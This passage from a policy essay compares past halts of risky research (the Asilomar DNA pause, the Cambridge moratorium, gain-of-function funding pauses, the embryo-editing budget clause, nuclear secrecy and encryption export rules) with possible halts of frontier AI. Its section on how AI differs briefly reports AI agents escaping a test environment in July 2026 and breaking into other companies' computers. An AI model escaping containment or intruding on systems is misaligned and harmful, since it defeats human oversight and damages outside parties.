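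| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, bacteria tested to grow only in the laboratory |

Some experiments remained off limits, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Work on more than ten litres of culture also had to wait if the product might be harmful. The rest could resume largely because participants realised that they could breed weakened bacteria and so make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They promised to share these strains freely.

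NIH turned the conference's recommendations into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976. The advisory committee had debated three versions in public meetings, and the final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH (1976). They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

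The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors, who could lose their funding for violations, but they were not law. Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Because researchers depended on public money, governments were later able to pause virus research too.

### How Cambridge stopped the experiments

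Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment. In February 1976 it placed a short classified notice in a local newspaper announcing a public meeting about the construction. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory. In June a Boston weekly put the dispute on its cover, and Alfred Vellucci, Cambridge's mayor and a longtime adversary of the university, called hearings. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat the research as a matter of local public health. The city council acted under Massachusetts law, which gave cities broad powers to remove or prevent nuisances and "causes of sickness".

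Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, but on 7 July the council voted 5–4 for three months. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written that autumn by local activist scientists, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The activists are probably right, since they complained that lower-level work was continuing at both universities. They also report that the council called the moratorium "good faith", which suggests the council relied at least partly on the universities' cooperation.

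The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan (1976) rejected a panel divided between supporters and opponents because each side would try to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of experts because scientists disagreed about the issue and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. Instead he appointed nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, and an infectious disease doctor. None did this kind of research. The board could hire consultants, question the universities' safety committees and inspect laboratory plans.

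The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. By then the moratorium, which was set for three months, had lasted about six months.

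On 7 February the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none, with Vellucci in favour. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Laboratories also had to train all their staff, put a community representative on their safety committees, and monitor whether experimental bacteria survived in workers' intestines. A new city committee could visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The city banned experiments that required more than P3 and EK2 containment.

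These rules delayed some scientists' work. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, complained to MIT that the city prohibited research he wanted to do, even though NIH allowed it. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready.

### Why Congress did not act, and what companies did

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate gene-splicing research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. None of the twelve became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes this to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists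 to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave regulation to local governments.

Scientists also lobbied hard. Walter Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of those who had first raised the alarm now believed, based on new findings, that the work could be done safely, and they tried to stop the toughest provisions. Universities wanted a federal law that would override local rules like Cambridge's, and Harvard withdrew its support from one bill when an amendment weakened that part, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. In January 1979 NIH eased its rules for *E. coli* experiments because none had done any harm, which further weakened the case for a statute.

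Without a statute, companies were mostly free of the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make the few private laboratories comply. But in 1982 the Congressional Research Service still described non-federal research as outside the guidelines, and Scheffler agrees that the guidelines did not constrain companies without federal grants.

Some companies chose locations to avoid local rules. Genentech, an early biotechnology company, chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, did gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological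 warfare laboratory, instead of waiting to do them in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Yet companies about to spend millions on a building were better off with strict rules that would last than with none. Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives wrote that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Biogen's enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules a year after passing them. The company helped to work out new ones, accepting inspections and health monitoring but objecting to a permit that the city could refuse to renew each year. The Genetics Institute, another young company, came to Cambridge in 1982 after residents had opposed it in Somerville and Boston, neither of which had rules when it arrived.

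### Putting the six questions to the scientists and the city

The scientists' pause needed no legal authority because it was only a request. Cambridge needed legal authority to stop gene-splicing, and a general power against filth and sickness was a weak legal basis. Officials in Boston and Somerville later doubted that they had the power to regulate it. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance had a stronger basis because elected councillors passed it specifically to regulate this research. In the 1980s the state's highest court upheld a separate local ban on storing toxic chemicals and held that federal law did not displace stricter local health rules. Whether the Constitution protects research itself is a separate question, which also arises over nuclear secrets and encryption.

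The scientists and the city could describe how recombinant DNA might hurt laboratory workers and neighbours, who had little say in the experiments, but could not name anyone it had hurt. Because evidence was lacking, the review board required the researchers to show that the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, this would have ended the research, since nobody can prove a new technique harmless to that standard. In practice, the board heard the evidence and approved the work with added precautions.

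The scientists had kept their agreement with each other, and NIH had published its guidelines two weeks before the Cambridge council voted. The council stepped in because residents had no part in the agreement and did not trust the people who had made it. Even if AI developers agree on a common safety standard, people outside the companies could object on the same grounds.

The scientists chose a mild measure, deferring two types of experiment and then replacing most of the pause with containment. The city's moratorium was also narrow, but the council could have chosen a milder measure by letting P3 work proceed under the new guidelines while the board studied them. The board's eventual recommendations were close to those guidelines, which suggests that this would have been about as safe. The moratorium probably did more for public trust than for safety. It caused only modest disruption,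 since Harvard had not yet built its laboratory, although MIT already had one.

The record on giving reasons and allowing appeals is mixed. The scientists published their reasons, and other scientists could dispute them, but the public had no say. Cambridge held open hearings, though Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers. The ordinance provides no way to appeal the closure of a laboratory, and the state court held in the chemicals case that health authorities did not have to give reasons for a regulation. A developer who received a written explanation when the government withdrew its model would be treated better in this respect than a Cambridge biologist.

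The scientists planned to end their pause once there was some resolution of the outstanding questions. That condition was vague, but they also planned a meeting to decide whether they had met it. Seven months into the pause, the meeting ended most of the restrictions. The city set an end date for its moratorium and then moved it. But the council also had a board preparing a report, after which the council would have to make a decision, and this made it harder to extend the moratorium indefinitely.

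### Did self-restraint work?

The usual account is that scientists saw a danger early, stopped, and resumed once they knew how to work safely. The record supports much of this. The pause held without inspectors or fines, and it led to rules that scientists accepted. But the absence of a disaster does not prove that the pause prevented one, because there would also have been none if the experiments had been safe all along.

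The pause also relied on voluntary restraint alone for less than two years before grant conditions backed it up, and that restraint weakened as the technique became valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone insulin. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan also examines a Harvard case in which scientists did experiments without the required agreement with NIH.

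Critics object more to who made the decisions and what they left out. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended Asilomar, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists were "essentially evaluating their own work". Kennedy complained at the time that they were making public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had a conflict of interest because it funded most of the research it was regulating. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If so, they paused partly to keep control over their own research.

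The debate also narrowed. Early in the decade, scientists and the public argued about whether anyone should alter human genes. By 1977, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes, they were mostly arguing about laboratory accidents and regulation. Involving the public did not reverse this. The Cambridge board said that the "philosophical issues" were beyond its remit and considered only health and safety.

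The critics are right that the scientists should not have decided alone, and Cambridge is the best evidence for this. Scientists had feared that outsiders would ban the research, but after months of listening to both sides, nine residents let it continue under slightly tighter rules. However, the residents had to judge only one kind of risk, in one city, and could build on guidelines that experts had already written. A citizens' board asked to set a capability limit for AI models would have no such guidelines.

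### How frontier AI differs

In 1974 only a few groups were planning gene-splicing experiments, and one public funder provided most of the money. Frontier AI development is also concentrated in a few organisations, but companies pay for it with money from investors and customers, so the US government cannot stop them by threatening to withdraw a grant.

The biologists also had less to gain by cheating than AI developers do. A scientist's main reward was publishing a discovery, which would have meant describing the forbidden experiment to colleagues. For this reason, Fredrickson planned in 1976 to ask journals to have authors report their containment procedures. An AI developer can sell a model, or use it to build the next one, without revealing its training methods. Companies began competing over gene-splicing only as the rules were taking shape, and the rules were already being loosened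 by the time that competition became intense. AI developers are trying to agree on a standard while already competing intensely.

The biologists could continue their research with much less danger by using weakened bacteria. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a test environment that no model can escape, but OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

The risks proved smaller than the biologists had feared. Three decades of research had produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident, according to the National Library of Medicine. Opponents of a halt on AI training can fairly cite this as a warning against acting on speculation. But the biologists learned that the risks were smaller by starting under strict containment and relaxing the rules as evidence came in, which works only if early mistakes do limited damage. The Cambridge council also acted before any known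 accident, whereas AI agents have already broken into the computers of companies that had no part in the experiment.

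## How governments stopped virus and embryo research by withholding money

In 1976 NIH made safety rules a condition of its grants for gene-splicing research. Since 2014 the US government has gone further and stopped some virus experiments by withholding funding. Since late 2015 Congress has also kept edited human embryos out of clinical trials through a short clause in a yearly spending law. The virus and embryo restrictions both work through a budget, but only the embryo clause binds people who take no federal money.

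### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The disputed experiments make dangerous viruses more infectious or deadly so that scientists can learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 two laboratories, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. The experiments prompted a year-long voluntary pause in such work, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

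The government intervened after a run of accidents in 2014. Two government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and officials found undeclared pathogens in insecure rooms. The Congressional Research Service points out that these accidents had nothing to do with the H5N1 studies. They were still relevant to the scientists' main defence, that good laboratories could do the work safely, because they happened in laboratories with excellent reputations.

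On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that it would give no new money to projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the airways (U.S. Government, 2014). The restriction did not cover most testing of natural strains. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The White House asked but did not require scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such work.

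The pause affected very few projects. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that paid for most of this work, wrote to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. NIAID had made 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. The Congressional Research Service says seven of the 18 projects later received exemptions. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that 21 projects had been paused and ten were eventually funded. On either count, officials let more than a third of the projects resume before the pause ended.

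The government planned to write a policy within a year, after a federal advisory board on biosecurity had weighed the risks and benefits and the National Academies had held a conference on the board's draft. In 2016 the board proposed extra oversight for the small subset of experiments that could produce highly transmissible and virulent pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The White House published guidance in January 2017, but NIH did not lift the funding pause until 19 December of that year, more than three years after it began.

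From then on, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed such proposals before NIH could fund them. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the work had to be scientifically sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and the benefits had to justify the risks. Applicants also had to show that no safer method would answer the question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long warned about these experiments, saw a loophole in that last condition, because only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. He still called the review a small step forward. Collins did not think the policy was a particularly significant change.

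The three years therefore settled who would decide, but people still dispute whether the experiments were worth the danger. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found broad consensus that the research can pose serious risks, but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

### Executive Order 14292

The Biden administration wrote a broader oversight policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, or wherever oversight was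 inadequate, and to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order's definition covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus.

NIH's *Implementation Update* stopped new applications two days later, and in June NIH suspended existing projects. The broader definition covered a different kind of research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. A drug-resistant strain made in a laboratory could hurt people, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is a strange main target for a rule inspired by pandemics.

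NIAID staff had tried to narrow the list by judging which projects met the definition. NIH's leadership called this inappropriate and ordered a pause on every project on the list, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

The replacement policy was due within 120 days, by early September 2025, but appeared on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is meant to produce any of seven results, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow. These results include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might produce such a result and may recommend funding only for those outside the ban.

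NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, kept the flagged projects paused until NIH had written its detailed rules and the review body existed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned date. Even on that schedule, the suspension would have lasted about 17 months. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were so broad that they would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some scientists who favour tighter regulation also feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules.

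According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require another statute. The executive order had called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any legislation needed. More than a year later, the policy assigned the subject to a working group.

### How a budget clause became a ban

The rule on embryos does apply to private clinics. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, nobody may test an unapproved drug or biological product on people without a research exemption, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this requirement for embryos edited for use in a pregnancy. The sponsor (the company or doctor running the trial) applies for the exemption, and the trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving the application.

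Since December 2015, the law that funds the FDA has forbidden it to spend money on acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Any such application counts as not received. The 30-day review period therefore never starts, the exemption that would allow the research never takes effect, and a doctor who goes ahead anyway breaks the older statute, even if the work is privately funded.

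The clause works as a ban, even though it does not tell doctors or companies to do anything, because the older statute requires permission and the clause stops the only agency that could give it. Another budget rule, the Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996, is not paired with a permit requirement. It bars the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos, but laboratories with other money may still do that research. In 2017 scientists in Oregon edited human embryos without federal funds, and they broke no federal law because they never tried to start a pregnancy.

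The clause is also so broad that it blocks mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain severe diseases. Britain legalised that treatment under licence in 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. An American doctor who used the technique transferred the embryo in Mexico, and the child was born in 2016.

### What a criminal law does differently

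Britain dealt with reproductive cloning more directly. In November 2001 a High Court judge held that the existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Within weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The act was short and applied to everyone, whether or not they received public money, but scientists with a licence could still clone embryos for research. A broader prohibition has since replaced the act.

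In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. China's official rules prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. Investigators said that He had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, fined him three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

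A grant condition would have done little to stop He Jiankui, because he did not need the grant. His prosecution came too late to protect the twins, although it probably deterred imitators. A government that relies on punishment accepts that someone may break the rule once. That may be tolerable for a clinic with a few patients, but it is a poor approach to an experiment whose first failure could start a pandemic.

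### How the halts answer the six questions

Legal authority was strongest for the embryo clause and the British act, because legislators passed each one to address a specific danger. The virus pauses relied on the government's general freedom to choose what it funds. Congress had also passed a law telling the White House science office to review its policies on dangerous pathogens, and the 2025 order cites that law. This authority is enough to refuse a new grant, but stopping a grant that a scientist already holds is easier to challenge. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025) would give the order the force of law.

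In 2014, the evidence that enhanced viruses were dangerous was indirect. Nobody had caught one, but officials knew that laboratories made mistakes and that the people at risk had no say. Embryo editing mainly puts the future child at risk, who may carry unintended mutations and pass them on. Many supporters of the embryo clause also objected on moral grounds to altering or destroying embryos at all, which is not evidence of harm to third parties in the same sense.

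Private restraint had a mixed record. The flu researchers kept their pause until they ended it themselves. The government stepped in because the accidents had weakened confidence in the people doing the work, not because anyone had broken the pause. Restraint failed more clearly in embryo editing. An international summit of scientists agreed in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before resolving the safety questions, but one scientist did so three years later.

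Officials had milder options in both virus cases. In 2014 they could have reviewed projects one at a time from the start, as they eventually did, though a short pause to design the review was reasonable. In 2025 they could have used the shorter list NIAID's staff had prepared. In the embryo case, Congress could have let the FDA judge each trial, since the agency can refuse unsafe ones, or exempted mitochondrial replacement.

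The procedures for giving reasons and hearing appeals were weak. The 2014 announcement gave reasons and offered exemptions, but the head of the agency that had withheld the money was the one who granted them. Executive Order 14292 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, though grant holders can still sue on other grounds. *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025 in a much wider round of cuts, and that judges ordered it to reverse some of them. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court, in an interim order, directed most such challenges to a court that can award money and generally cannot restore a grant. The embryo clause has the weakest procedure, because the application counts as not received and the sponsor never gets a decision to appeal.

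Researchers also worry that officials will use grant conditions for purposes unrelated to safety. In November 2026 AIBS (2026), a biologists' association, joined 70 other organisations in asking Congress to block a proposed White House budget office rule that they believe would open NIH grants to political interference. Later that month, AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that blocking the rule depended on a temporary spending law. Congress would be using a spending law to restrain officials, as it used the embryo clause to restrain scientists.

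Each virus pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, but the government controlled the timing and missed its own deadline both times. The embryo clause lapses every year unless Congress renews it, but this safeguard is limited because the clause is part of a huge spending bill that few members would reject over one sentence. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

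### Why this works poorly on AI developers

A grant condition is powerful when the recipient stands to lose much more than the forbidden experiment is worth. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from life-science funding for up to five years. Johns Hopkins University received more than $800 million from NIH in 2024, so five years without it would cost over $4 billion. No virologist's project is worth that to a university, so its administrators will supervise the laboratory themselves. The government also uses this leverage over research it does not fund, by requiring universities to report dangerous experiments.

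An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and is warned that refusal may affect its chances of getting federal money later. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, and argues that only Congress can close it. Frontier AI developers rely on private money, so funding conditions like these would not bind most of them. Unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern, the 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research, including AI models that design new pathogens, and applies only once someone proposes to make the organism.

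The government does supply AI developers with other things, including contracts. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so it could have given up its contract more easily than Johns Hopkins could give up its NIH grants. Losing a contract can do more damage if it scares off other customers, and the Defense Department has already put pressure on Anthropic in this way. Even so, a developer that believed it was close to a decisive lead would probably accept those losses.

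Federal land gives the government more direct control, but over a smaller part of the industry. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres in 2025, and it could write limits on training into the leases. But developers have built most of their large data centres on private land, and a company that disliked the lease terms could do the same.

Electricity is harder to replace, since a large data centre can use as much as a city. But the federal government controls only part of the supply. State commissions regulate the utilities that serve most customers, while a federal commission oversees transmission between states. Utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike, so refusing a connection because of what the chips compute would probably require a new law. Some developers also run their own gas turbines. A refusal would delay the next data centre but wouldn't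 stop training in those that already have power.

The Commerce Department can refuse to let a company send advanced chips to a data centre in the Gulf, but its export powers do not cover an ordinary sale of the same chips to a data centre in Texas. Refusing export licences could therefore keep American developers from moving abroad to escape a halt, but it could not impose the halt at home.

The US Constitution also limits the conditions that the government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require organisations it funded to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled their speech outside the funded programme. A developer ordered to stop all training to keep one contract would argue that this condition also reached beyond the funded work. The argument is weaker if courts treat training as conduct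 rather than speech, but it would give the company a reason to sue instead of complying.

The embryo clause suggests a more effective method, but Congress would first have to make it illegal to train a frontier model without a licence. It could then halt training by forbidding the licensing agency to spend money on reviewing applications. That halt would bind every developer in the country, but as with the embryo clause, there would be no decision to appeal against and little debate over renewal. Without a licensing law, cutting an agency's AI budget would only leave fewer officials to monitor developers.

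## How the US tried to restrict nuclear and encryption knowledge

Congress required licences for nuclear reactors long before anyone proposed them for training AI models. It also made some ideas about nuclear weapons secret, no matter who had them. From the 1970s to the 1990s, officials tried to restrict knowledge of encryption too, under much weaker laws. Both attempts to restrict knowledge faced First Amendment challenges. The First Amendment would also limit a halt on AI development to the extent that training, releasing or running a model counts as speech.

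### From a state monopoly to licences

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to own the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and nearly all the plants that produced them. Companies mainly worked as its contractors. The monopoly displaced almost nobody, because the government had paid for the wartime bomb project and there was no private nuclear industry.

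By the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own and run reactors, but only with a licence from the commission, and the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. Congress separated the two roles in 1974 by splitting the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. A government that began licensing AI training today would be moving the other way, bringing a private industry under public control, and the owners would have much more to lose.

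Both acts also created a category of secrets called restricted data. Under the 1954 act, it covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and using those materials to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that under this theory the government only has to show that the information fits the definition and that the person publishing it had the knowledge the statute requires, such as reason to believe it would help a foreign country. The government does not have to show that anyone leaked the information.

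### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of decisions they should make and did not protect the country. Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

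The secretaries of state and defence told the court that publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, said that the public literature did not contain the design described in the article. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the information. One of the magazine's expert statements drew on an article by Bethe.

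The judge, Robert Warren, thought Morland's article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that the history was old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute had covered it. He compared Morland's article to reports of wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government might keep out of print.

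Warren also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. On 26 March he ordered the magazine not to publish the restricted data until a full trial.

This argument needs a limit. Let q be the extra chance of a catastrophe if the article appears, H the harm the catastrophe would do, and C the harm of wrongly suppressing the article. The injunction is worthwhile if

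q × H > C.

Warren treated H as almost unlimited and did not estimate q. If H is large enough, the inequality holds however small q is, so a judge who always reasoned this way would grant an injunction whenever officials described a terrible enough outcome. The usual test prevents this by requiring the harm to be direct and immediate. Warren found that the harm met this requirement, although he acknowledged that a country would still need advanced industry and skilled scientists to use the article.

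In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the information was already public. The government admitted that a report containing the three main concepts had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library after officials declassified it by mistake. Warren held that the mistake had not put the report in the public domain, and that newspaper articles touching on the concepts were too vague to have made them public. But in September other newspapers printed the information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, so other judges don't have to follow Warren's reasoning, though the restricted data provisions are still in force.

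### Pressure on cryptographers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, dominated the field and published almost nothing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. No statute made such ideas secret from the moment they were created, so the NSA had to look for other ways to control them.

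In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineers' association that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting that autumn might break arms export law. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead, but presented his students' papers himself because the university's lawyer thought the students would be harder to defend. The next year the patent office, at the NSA's request, forbade George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to discuss an encryption device he had invented. It lifted the order within months, after academics protested. Also in 1978, the Justice Department's lawyers advised that using arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptography would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

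The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an arrangement with universities. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send the NSA their papers for review before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, who was in the group, dissented. The arrangement let the NSA see some papers early without going to court, but it depended on the authors' goodwill and did not control software.

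The government relied on export licences to restrict encryption software. In the early 1990s its rules put encryption programs on the same list as weapons, and it treated posting one on the internet as an export. Companies could easily get approval only for weak products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours by trying keys on about 250 computers. A 128-bit key would have taken the same machines 2⁸⁸ times as long, which is why customers abroad wanted keys of that length and the NSA wanted to keep them from getting them.

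In 1994, under these rules, the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book with encryption programs printed in it, but refused him a licence for a disk holding the same programs. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling their own strong encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption software to the Commerce Department's export rules, and in January 2000 the department let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

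### Whether code is speech

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Three lawsuits over encryption asked whether the First Amendment protects it.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The panel said cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. It found the licensing rules to be a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no firm deadline, and no judge could review a refusal. EFF, a digital rights group that backed the suit, still credits its cases from that decade with helping to establish that "code is speech". But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the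 opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never led to a ruling.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. Film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 that code is speech, but it upheld an order against Corley because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not anything it expressed.

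In February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had challenged a New Jersey law against sharing files for 3D-printed guns with people who are not licensed manufacturers. Krause (2026), writing for a unanimous panel, rejected the claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code could be protected but found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

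In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) ask the Supreme Court, on the company's behalf, to reverse this ruling. They say the courts disagree about when to consider the code's function. In *Junger*, the court first accepted that source code was speech and then looked at its function to decide how much protection it deserved. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so a program that mainly performs a task may get no First Amendment protection.

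| Ruling | What the court decided about code | Where it binds federal trial courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Source code is expressive, and licensing it was an unlawful prior restraint | Nowhere, because the court withdrew it |
| *Junger* (2000) | The First Amendment protects source code, but function affects how strictly | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee |
| *Corley* (2001) | Code is speech, but rules aimed at its function get a lighter test | Connecticut, New York, Vermont |
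| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | The First Amendment covers code only if the speaker shows that it is expressive | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, the Virgin Islands |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A developer suing there could cite *Bernstein*, but no judge would have to follow it.

### The six questions for secrets and software

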